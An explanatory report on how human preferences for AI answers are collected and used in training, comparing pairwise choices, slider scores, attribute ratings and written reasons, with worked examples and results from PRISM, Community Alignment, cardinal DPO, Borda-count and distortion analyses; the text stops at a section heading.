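# Rating scales, written reasons and pairwise choice in collecting human preferences for AI

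## What formats are used to ask people which AI answers they prefer?

To collect human preferences, chatbot developers record which answers people like and, sometimes, how much they like them and why. The large language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. This makes the model fluent, but it does not make the model respond to requests as people intended, and the model can reproduce falsehoods and abuse from the writing. Developers therefore show people some of the model's answers, ask for judgments, and train the model further on those judgments. A collection of these judgments is called a preference dataset.

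People can express their preferences by picking the better of two answers, scoring each one, rating its separate qualities, or writing down what was good and bad about it. The format matters mainly when people disagree, because it largely determines what anyone can later learn about the disagreement.

### How judgments train a model

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common procedure with three stages. First, developers train the language model on good sample answers. Next, they use the human judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score. Answers that people preferred should tend to score higher than those they turned down. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula, links the gap between two scores to the chance that a person picks one answer over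 the other. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the language model can overfit to the reward model.

The reward model replaces the raters during that last stage, and it can reflect only what they were able to express in answering the original question. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train directly on the same judgments, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

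### The formats

In a pairwise choice, also called an A/B or binary choice, a person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Some designs also allow a tie. In a best-of-four choice, the person picks a favourite from four answers. This implies three pairwise results, since the favourite beat each of the others, but it doesn't show how those three compare with each other. A full ranking puts all the answers in order. A ranking of k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs (*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, 2026), so ranking four answers yields six.

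A score is a number given to a single answer. On a Likert scale, the rater picks one of a few ordered options, such as five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A visual analogue scale is a slider between two labelled ends. The software stores the slider's position as a number, which the rater may never see. A binary label, the coarsest kind of score, is a yes or no to a question such as whether the answer is harmful. A score for one quality of an answer, such as factuality or fluency, is called an attribute rating.

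Raters can also write a rationale, which explains their judgment in their own words. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters marked passages they liked in green and passages they disliked in red, and gave reasons for the marks, so each reason was tied to particular words. Someone can also score an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

Designers often mix formats. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that handle sensitive information, several annotators chose between two answers to each prompt and labelled each answer for whether it leaked something private or left out something the task required. They then described any leak or omission in free text and gave a reason.

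Choices and rankings are ordinal data, which give the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Scores are cardinal data, which can also express preference strength, or how much better a person finds one answer than another. Sorting a set of scores gives a ranking, from which the original scores can't be recovered. However, the distances between scores are reliable only if raters use the scale consistently. A difference of twenty points near the middle of the scale may mean something different from the same difference near the top, and two people with equally strong preferences may score the answers twenty points apart and five points apart.

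Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off between information and effort. Comparing answers comes naturally to people, and comparisons are easy to collect, but they don't show how strong a preference is or why someone holds it. Scores and written feedback provide more information but take more work to collect.

### Five causes of disagreement

Two people may judge the same answers differently for several reasons. They may hold different values and so disagree about whether a feature is a merit or a fault. They may agree on the merits but weigh them differently, with one caring more about brevity and the other about detail. They may have read the prompt differently and so judged the answers as replies to different questions. They may use the rating scale differently, so that the same opinion becomes a 60 from someone who stays near the middle and a 90 from someone who uses the ends. Or one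 of them may have made an error, such as a misreading or a careless click.

How a developer should respond to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. People with different values may need different answers, or a compromise that someone has to justify. If raters weigh qualities such as brevity differently, a setting for length might be enough. An ambiguous prompt calls for a clarifying question, uneven use of the rating scale for a statistical correction, and rater error for better instructions or more raters. A developer who treats every disagreement as error will average away differences in values along with the mistakes. A format is more useful for studying disagreement if it lets researchers distinguish more of these causes.

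Two kinds of agreement help to narrow down why people's judgments differ. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgment on the same item, and test-retest agreement is how often one person repeats a judgment when asked again later. Each is hard to interpret without the other. If two people both prefer answer A, and each reports this correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, they will agree 82% of the time, either because both report correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both make an error (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Each will also match their own first answer 82% of the time when asked twice. An inter-rater agreement of 82% would therefore be no evidence that they want different things. If they agreed only 60% of the time while each still repeated 82% of their own judgments, such errors could not explain the difference.

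Test-retest agreement has its own weaknesses, because people remember their earlier answers and because they change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one community annotator re-rated a set of images six months after the first round. The two rounds agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and larger disagreements count more. Most of the changes were a single step on the scale. The researchers examined some of the mismatches and concluded that the annotator had grown more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. A single annotator can't show how consistent people are in general, but the result suggests that a changed rating may reflect a new standard rather than a mistake.

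### Three raters and one prompt

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how two groups of users might want different replies, one that affirms their faith and one that is secular. The example below uses two such replies to show how the formats differ. Answer A offers religious comfort and answer B offers secular comfort. The three raters, their scores and their reasons are invented.

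Ana scores answer A at 62 and answer B at 55 because A is shorter. Ben scores A at 70 and B at 66 because A affirms faith. Chandra scores A at 10 and B at 90 because the religion in A feels imposed.

| Format | Ana | Ben | Chandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A | A | B |
| Slider scores for A and B | 62 and 55 | 70 and 66 | 10 and 90 |
| Five-step scale for A and B | 4 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
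| Acceptable or not, for A and B | yes and yes | yes and yes | no and yes |
| Attribute rating of A, "fits my values" | middling | high | very low |
| Written reason | A is shorter | A affirms faith | the religion feels imposed |

(The five-step row cuts the slider into equal fifths, the row below it treats anything above 50 as acceptable, and the attribute ratings are guesses from the reasons.)

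With pairwise choice, A wins by two votes to one. The votes don't distinguish Ana from Ben, although a longer version of A might lose Ana's vote and would probably keep Ben's. Chandra's vote for B could have any cause on the list except scale use.

The scores reverse the result of the vote. A averages about 47 and B about 70, because Chandra's gap of 80 points far outweighs Ana's 7 and Ben's 4. We can't tell from these six scores whether the reversal is right. Chandra may be badly upset by A, or may move every slider to one end or the other. Chandra's scores for other answers would help to show which. The scores also distinguish Ana from Ben no better than the votes did. On a coarser scale, whether a small preference shows up can depend on where the boundaries fall. With five steps, Ana's preference survives because 62 and 55 fall in different steps, while Ben's disappears because both of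 his scores fall in the same one.

Attribute ratings do better here. Ben and Chandra give opposite ratings for "fits my values", which suggests that their values differ, and a rating for length would pick out Ana. But someone had to think of asking about values and length beforehand. The written reasons didn't require that, and theirs is the only row that clearly shows all three people doing different things. However, people can be mistaken about the reasons they give.

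Two causes are mostly hidden in every row. If Ben meant to favour B but moved the wrong slider, only asking Ben again would be likely to show it. If Ana took the "loss" to be a lost football match, the record would show it only if Ana mentioned it in the reason.

A best-of-four choice would add two more replies, C and D. Suppose C is even shorter and Ana picks it. The record would then contain her preference for C over A, B and D, but no comparison between A and B.

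### How PRISM collects judgments

Several recent datasets, including PRISM, Meta's Community Alignment, and OpenAI's CoVal, are designed to record how people's preferences differ instead of averaging them out. They also make more use of written reasons.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and the qualities they wanted in an AI model. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something people around them would disagree on.

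In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and received up to four answers from different models, which were told to stay within about 50 words. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number, because Kirk and colleagues worried that seeing it would lead participants to anchor their scores in one conversation to those in another.

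The model with the highest score generated the answers for the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, the participant scored two answers from this model at a time, generated with some randomness in the wording. These answers were more alike than the opening ones and their scores were closer together, so most of the contrast in the dataset is in the first turn.

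When the conversation ended, the participant used sliders again to rate the winning model's first answer on a list of attributes. One set of statements asked how well the model had done ("The response was well-written"), and a matching set asked why the participant had chosen the answer ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). Participants could mark a statement as not applicable. The survey had already asked how important the same attributes were in general, so researchers can compare what people say they want with how they rate a particular answer. Finally, participants wrote in their own words what was good, bad and missing in the conversation as a whole, and what an ideal exchange would have looked like. These comments averaged 29 words.

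Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for using scores. Scores encourage subjectivity, which suited a project about personal and cultural differences. They also let researchers test whether cardinal data (scores) are better for reward models than ordinal data (rankings), since scores can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. Finally, scores show how strongly people prefer an answer, while a choice between two answers shows only which one they prefer.

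Kirk and colleagues concede that scoring has serious drawbacks. It takes more thought than choosing, which makes each person's judgments noisier, and scores are harder to compare between people. They also accept that the freedom they gave participants, including the scales, complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power. They were somewhat cautious when converting scores into wins and losses between models, setting a tie threshold of 5 points, so Ben's 4-point preference for the religious answer would have counted as no preference.

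In PRISM, people give attribute ratings only to the winning answer. Chandra would have rated the secular answer's attributes, but would have rated the religious answer only on the overall slider. A statement about choosing the secular answer for its values might have given some sign of the problem. The free text could have filled the gap, but it concerns the whole conversation, and Chandra might have written about something else.

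### How Community Alignment collects judgments

Zhang and colleagues asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick one of four answers in each turn of a conversation, without scoring them. Conversations ran for two to four turns. The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

In 28% of conversations in the dataset's first release, in 2025, annotators also explained their choice in each turn. (A second round of collection enlarged the dataset later that year.) The reasons averaged 53 words, and each explained a single choice, whereas PRISM has one comment for a whole conversation. Annotators had to write their reasons in English, whatever language they were chatting in, so that staff could check their quality.

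This design records how strongly people prefer an answer only when they put it into words. Ben's mild liking for A and Chandra's aversion to it would each count as one pick. But each reason is tied to a specific choice among four texts, so a reader can check the reason against the choice.

The version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives a total of 233,319 comparisons in the dataset. Each comparison is one best-of-four choice in one turn, and the codebook for the data supports this. The first release held 74,878 conversations, with 67,811 choices in the second turn, 33,566 in the third and 16,114 in the fourth. Adding one first-turn choice per conversation gives 192,369, about 230 more than the 192,137 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues reported for that release. Counting each choice as three pairs would have tripled the total.

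Researchers who train on pairs usually expand such choices into pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this in their experiments with four-answer sets, matching the chosen answer against each of the three rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later study of sycophancy in language models, also uses expanded pairs from Community Alignment. Expanded this way, the Community Alignment dataset holds close to 700,000 pairs. Each choice produces three of these pairs, so they are not separate judgments, and a single careless click produces three wrong pairs.

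### Why several people should judge the same prompt

For studying disagreement, the most important feature of Community Alignment is that it has many people's judgments on the same prompts, which has little to do with format. Of its 90,256 conversations, 62,295 opened with a prompt the researchers had prepared, and 2,582 prompts have judgments from at least ten people each. (The researchers began with 1,146 prompts in English and had them translated, so each language version evidently counts as a separate prompt.) In PRISM, only the person who wrote the prompt judges each set of answers.

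A little notation shows why this makes a difference. Suppose the score that person i gives on prompt p is a sum of four parts:

y(i, p) = a(p) + b(i) + c(i, p) + e(i, p)

Here a(p) is how good most people think the answers to that prompt are, b(i) is how generously this person scores in general, c(i, p) is the person's own taste in this case, and e(i, p) is error. If ten people score the same answers, a(p) is the same for all ten, so any differences in their scores come from the people. If only one person scores them, a low score may mean that the answers were poor or that this person disliked what others would have enjoyed, and no calculation can separate the two.

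Collecting more conversations per person does not solve the problem, because people pick their own topics. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject a particular model might handle badly. Men would then appear to dislike that model when they had only asked it harder questions. To analyze which models people prefer, the researchers use a subset of participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

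The researchers also searched PRISM for cases where different people happened to ask nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed among people who asked nearly the same question, which is decent evidence that the disagreement in PRISM does not come only from differences in topic. It was not a controlled comparison, because the models answered each participant live and the fourteen people were not all scoring the same texts.

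Overlap between annotators also has limits. In Community Alignment, it covers only the opening turn, because annotators wrote every later prompt themselves. And if ten people each judge an item once, their answers can show that they differ, but not whether they would differ in the same way next week. Separating a person's taste, c(i, p), from their slips, e(i, p), requires the same person to judge the item again.

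### Preferences for answers that nobody showed

No format collects judgments of answers that people aren't shown. If all the answers on the screen are secular, Ben can choose among them, score them or rate them on twenty attributes, and the data will still hold no judgment of a religious answer. Free text comes closest to an exception, since Ben could write that he would have liked some mention of faith, and PRISM's closing question does ask what was missing. Such a comment suggests what he wanted, but it doesn't show how he would have received an actual religious reply.

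Zhang and colleagues found that this gap is common in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, using 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, participants chose among a model's default answer and three others selected to differ in values. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from cross-national research on values: traditional against secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) against self-expression (an emphasis on individual autonomy). People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models were almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer, and the same was true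 of survival answers.

As a remedy, they asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". To test this, they took prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers: ordinary answers from a single model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from a single model. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always picked the answer closer to a given value. The researchers then trained models on each set and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's on that value, where 50% would mean no change.

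When the smaller of two Llama models was trained with DPO to favour traditional values, its win rate was 49% with ordinary answers from one model, 56% with answers from 21 models, and 81% with the varied answers. For self-expression, a value the models already leaned towards, the win rates were 68%, 63% and 96%. The format and the judge's rule stayed the same, so the gain came from the candidate answers. Adding more models did little because they tended to give the same kinds of answer.

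In one test, the varied answers did worse than PRISM's originals, at 43% against 49%. The researchers were steering the smaller model towards survival values, using the one method of the four that placed sample choices in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The judge, which both supplied the training choices and marked the results, matched the researchers' own labels in only 86% of cases on one value dimension and 78% on the other. Zhang and colleagues rightly regard the negative finding as the stronger of the two. If methods cannot learn a simple preference from ordinary candidates even when one judge applies it throughout, they are unlikely to learn it from thousands of inconsistent people. Varied candidates could plausibly help with preferences beyond these two dimensions, but the experiment did not test this.

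Community Alignment gives annotators three varied answers and one default answer in the first turn, and four varied answers in each later turn. Because annotators chose from a wider range of answers than a chatbot user normally gets, the share who picked a religious or a traditional answer is not an estimate of how many people are unhappy with the answers they receive now.

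## What does a simple A/B choice leave out?

An A/B choice records only which of two answers a person preferred, yet a reward model trained on such choices has to give every answer a number. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. If r(A) and r(B) are the hidden values of two answers, the probability that someone picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers of equal value each win half the time. A gap of 1 in value gives the better answer 73% of the choices, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula also works in reverse. If A wins a share p of its contests with B, the gap is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a more lopsided vote implies a stronger preference. This makes sense if everyone has the same underlying preference and people make mistakes more often when two answers are close in value.

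### Inferring strength from frequency

The formula suits contestants who meet repeatedly, such as sports teams. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast two of its uses in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, 130 models had averaged more than 26,000 contests each. In a dataset for training a reward model, each answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer.

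A single win for A can't show whether A would win 55 times in 100 or 99. If each answer's score were independent of the others, the best fit to a single win would be an infinite gap, because a wider gap always makes the observed choice more probable. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that scores answers by their features, so evidence from one pair affects the scores of similar answers. If concise answers win 80% of their comparisons with rambling ones, the network learns a moderate advantage for concision. The estimate of strength therefore comes from many different pairs and people, none of whom reported how strongly they preferred the answer they chose.

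A second problem is that A/B choices don't measure how much better one answer is, even with more votes on each pair. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two comparisons. In one, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times, so the Bradley-Terry model infers the same gap in value for both. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people can tell which answer is better, and people can do that reliably even when the only difference is a trivial but obvious flaw.

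In the vote by Ana, Ben and Chandra, A beats B two to one, which gives A an advantage of ln 2, or about 0.69, even though B has the higher mean score (70.3 against 47.3). B would keep the higher mean as long as Chandra preferred B by more than 11 points, the total by which Ana and Ben favour A. The vote would be two to one whether Chandra preferred B by 1 point or 80. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers also reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's pick before training, so even the two-to-one split is lost.

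### Why a better algorithm can't recover the missing strength

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem lies in the data. No algorithm that sees only which answer won each comparison can select the most preferred model for every set of candidate models and every preference over them, however many comparisons it gets.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model 1 answers a medical question better and model 2 writes a better poem. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem. Their choices produce identical datasets, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they value less.

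The strength of a preference matters only if training involves trade-offs. If one model could give the best answer to every prompt, ranking the answers to each prompt would be enough. To see whether trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of DPO, which trains directly on choices. The average loss (the error DPO minimizes) fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The run improved some answers at the expense of others, with no information about which mattered more.

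Sun and colleagues defend A/B choices by arguing that a reward model is meant to find good answers, so it only needs to put them in the right order. The order is enough when a system writes several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The argument is less convincing for the last stage of training, where the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Stretching the gaps would therefore produce a different model, even if the order stayed the same.

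### Asking what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to put the answer they preferred on top and type the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers informally estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. For some judgments, they used a different unit, in which a reference improvement counted as 1.

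The amounts look sensible in the paper's two examples. A labeller gave 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures when the alternative was the error text "#NAME?", and 0.13 for the more formal of two accurate definitions of "nuclear family".

For a broader test, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on choices and another on amounts, then compared the preference strengths implied by each with held-out amounts. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. This is good evidence that the amounts hold a learnable signal beyond which answer people preferred. It doesn't show that the amounts measure importance correctly, and the test favours the model trained to minimize this kind of error.

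They also report that the standardized amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than they would under a logistic curve, and count this against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument is weaker because the model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judgments about a given pair, and that assumption puts little constraint on how the gaps are spread across thousands of different pairs.

### Does training on amounts produce a better model?

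In three training experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a version they call cardinal DPO, which trains the model to match the stated amount instead of only making the preferred answer more probable.

In the smallest experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Cardinal DPO favoured that model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%, counting both as right if the labeller was indifferent. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because people judged the outcome the method was meant to improve. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the setup and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller.

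The second experiment replaced people with an existing reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. Ordinary DPO learned which answer in each pair scored higher, while cardinal DPO learned the exact difference. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average score and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that preference strengths would be worth collecting even if doing so yielded only a tenth as much data. But the strengths in this experiment contained no human error, so the result shows the benefit of perfect information about strength.

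The third experiment used the real amounts to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by another AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the better answer wins on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the better answer wins on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
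| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got about as many pairs right overall but did better on the important ones and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The differences on substance are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. They also depend on a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the loosest setting tested, cardinal DPO scored 75.6% and ordinary DPO scored 47.2%, weighted by amount. At the tightest, they scored 28.2% and 22.8%. Cardinal DPO led each time, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

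### What the money argument doesn't settle

The theorem is about one person's preference, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. They say they are not trying to combine different people's preferences. The proof therefore shows that choices don't reveal how a developer weighs medicine against poetry, but not that Chandra's aversion to answer A should outweigh two other people's mild preferences for it.

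The payments were also hypothetical, so labellers lost no money by typing a large number. Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments differed little, but that research concerned other goods, and people have little practice in pricing a slightly better paragraph. Different labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items. Each training item had only one labeller, so the dataset provides little evidence about how people differ.

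Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Chandra, who has a low income, might offer $2 to avoid an upsetting answer, while Ana, who has a high income, offers $3 for a slightly shorter answer. Whitfill and Slocum assume that wealth has no such effect. They also divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which would remove much of the difference between rich and poor labellers. But this would also remove the difference between someone who cares a great deal about the answers and someone who hardly cares. The corrected amounts can show which improvements matter most to Chandra, but they are a poor guide to whether an improvement matters more to her than to Ana.

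### What happens when people with different values are pooled

A two-to-one vote gives the reward model the same data whether the dissenting rater made a mistake or has different values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what standard they applied.

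They prove that, with hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to another one in the set. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, the win rate it predicts for each answer, averaged over the answer's opponents, must equal the actual average win rate. Otherwise, a small change in the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow it only approximately.

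With only A and B in the set, the Borda count is the same as the vote, and A wins. Suppose the set also includes X and Y, two clumsier versions of the secular answer B. All three raters prefer B to X and Y. Ana and Ben also prefer A to X and Y, while Chandra prefers both X and Y to A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against X | Against Y | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
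| B | 1/3 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and A still beats B by two to one. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the data depends partly on chance during sampling.

Borda count rewards answers that are widely acceptable, whether or not anyone loves them. That can protect people from answers that a large minority strongly dislikes, though it also tends to favour bland ones. Borda count can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot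 to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average gain is 3.2 points, but users would vote against the mention by four to one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that choices from a varied population rank answers by their average value when the differences between people behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. They also prove that no algorithm can recover this ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This second result matters more for a report about disagreement than Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, because it concerns populations.

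Average value also has problems as a goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could mean catering to a dangerous minority. People can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count, and raters whose scores are averaged have a reason to exaggerate.

Their experiment shows the effect of hidden context in real data. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in one half of a dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score.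 The ranges accounted for more of the variation when the two halves were pooled. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the failure rate to 13% in the better of two versions, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Pooled choices can therefore contain signs that raters applied different standards, but a person still has to work out what those standards were.

### How much value can be lost?

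*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss with a ratio called distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any model could give people to the average value that the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 means that the trained model always does as well as the best possible model, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best possible model would give people twice as much value on average. The paper assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more.

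If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. Ordinary reward-model training, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for ordinary training |
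|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer shows only how they rank the answers. When people hesitate, they sometimes pick the answer they like less, and how often they do so gives some information about how strongly they prefer the other.

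A small example shows why the loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half its contests. All the other answers tie with each other, so the whole dataset looks like coin flips. No method could find the special answer from these choices, although its average value is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08.

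One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. For ordinary training, adding back the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make distortion grow exponentially with β, or without any limit if the pairs are sampled in certain ways. The examples that show this depend on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can get when the two match.

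These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person, then measured the results against other ratings. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups reduced this to 1.08. In theory, its distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite. Knowing who made each choice can therefore make up for some of what the choice leaves out.

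### What choices do well, and how they can carry some strength

Choices are easy to make and need no shared scale, which are practical advantages that these theorems don't cover. Some designs also record a little about how strong a preference is, most simply by allowing ties. The simulations in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) assume that the chance of a tie is one third when two answers are equally good and shrinks as the gap between them grows. Under this assumption, which is not a finding about people, a tie is evidence that the gap is small.

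Other designs let people say that one answer is "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these options as ordered steps and trains a reward model to predict which step a person will choose. About 85% of the model's predictions on new data were within one step of the person's answer, though allowing a one-step error makes this a fairly lenient test. People may also use "slightly better" inconsistently, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found when raters repeated their judgments.

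Response times are attractive because a website can record them at almost no cost and without asking people extra questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes from earlier experiments that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. When the options differ greatly in value, the evidence reaches a threshold quickly.

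Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. In principle, this reduces the distortion to 1. The proof assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model and all need the same amount of evidence before deciding. If they needed different amounts, a cautious rater with a strong preference could look like a quick rater with a weak one.

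The evidence outside simulations is thin. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. They compared its estimates with the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the estimate reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone. Both are close to perfect, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than reading two long answers.

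Response times have so far failed to improve reward models trained on actual AI answers. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and four people judged each pair. The times did not help even though the researchers used them only to rank each worker's own choices by strength, and grouped texts of similar length. The workers had also rated separate qualities and written justifications, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference, so a simpler task might give a better result. Asking workers directly whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score on a standard test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

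Agreement among the four raters worked best as a measure of preference strength, with a gain of 3.0 points. But it has a serious flaw for studying disagreement. If two raters strongly prefer a religious answer and two strongly prefer a secular one, the method treats the pair as a weak preference, just as it would if none of the four cared.

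## Do numeric scores mean the same thing from one person to the next?

A slider score can record how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a single A/B choice can't. But a score of 70 depends both on what a person thought of the answer and on how that person tends to use sliders. Survey researchers call these tendencies response styles and have studied them mostly with questions about products, attitudes and happiness.

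*Response styles in marketing research* (Baumgartner and Steenkamp, 2001) examines five response styles. People with an extreme style favour the ends of the scale, and people with a middle style stay near the centre. Acquiescent people tend to agree with almost any statement, while disacquiescent people tend to disagree. The fifth style is answering with little regard to the question. Acquiescence could affect PRISM's opening survey, which asked participants how far they agreed that various qualities matter in an AI model. PRISM's sliders for rating answers contained no statement to agree with, but a generous person could still score everything high.

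### How much habits vary

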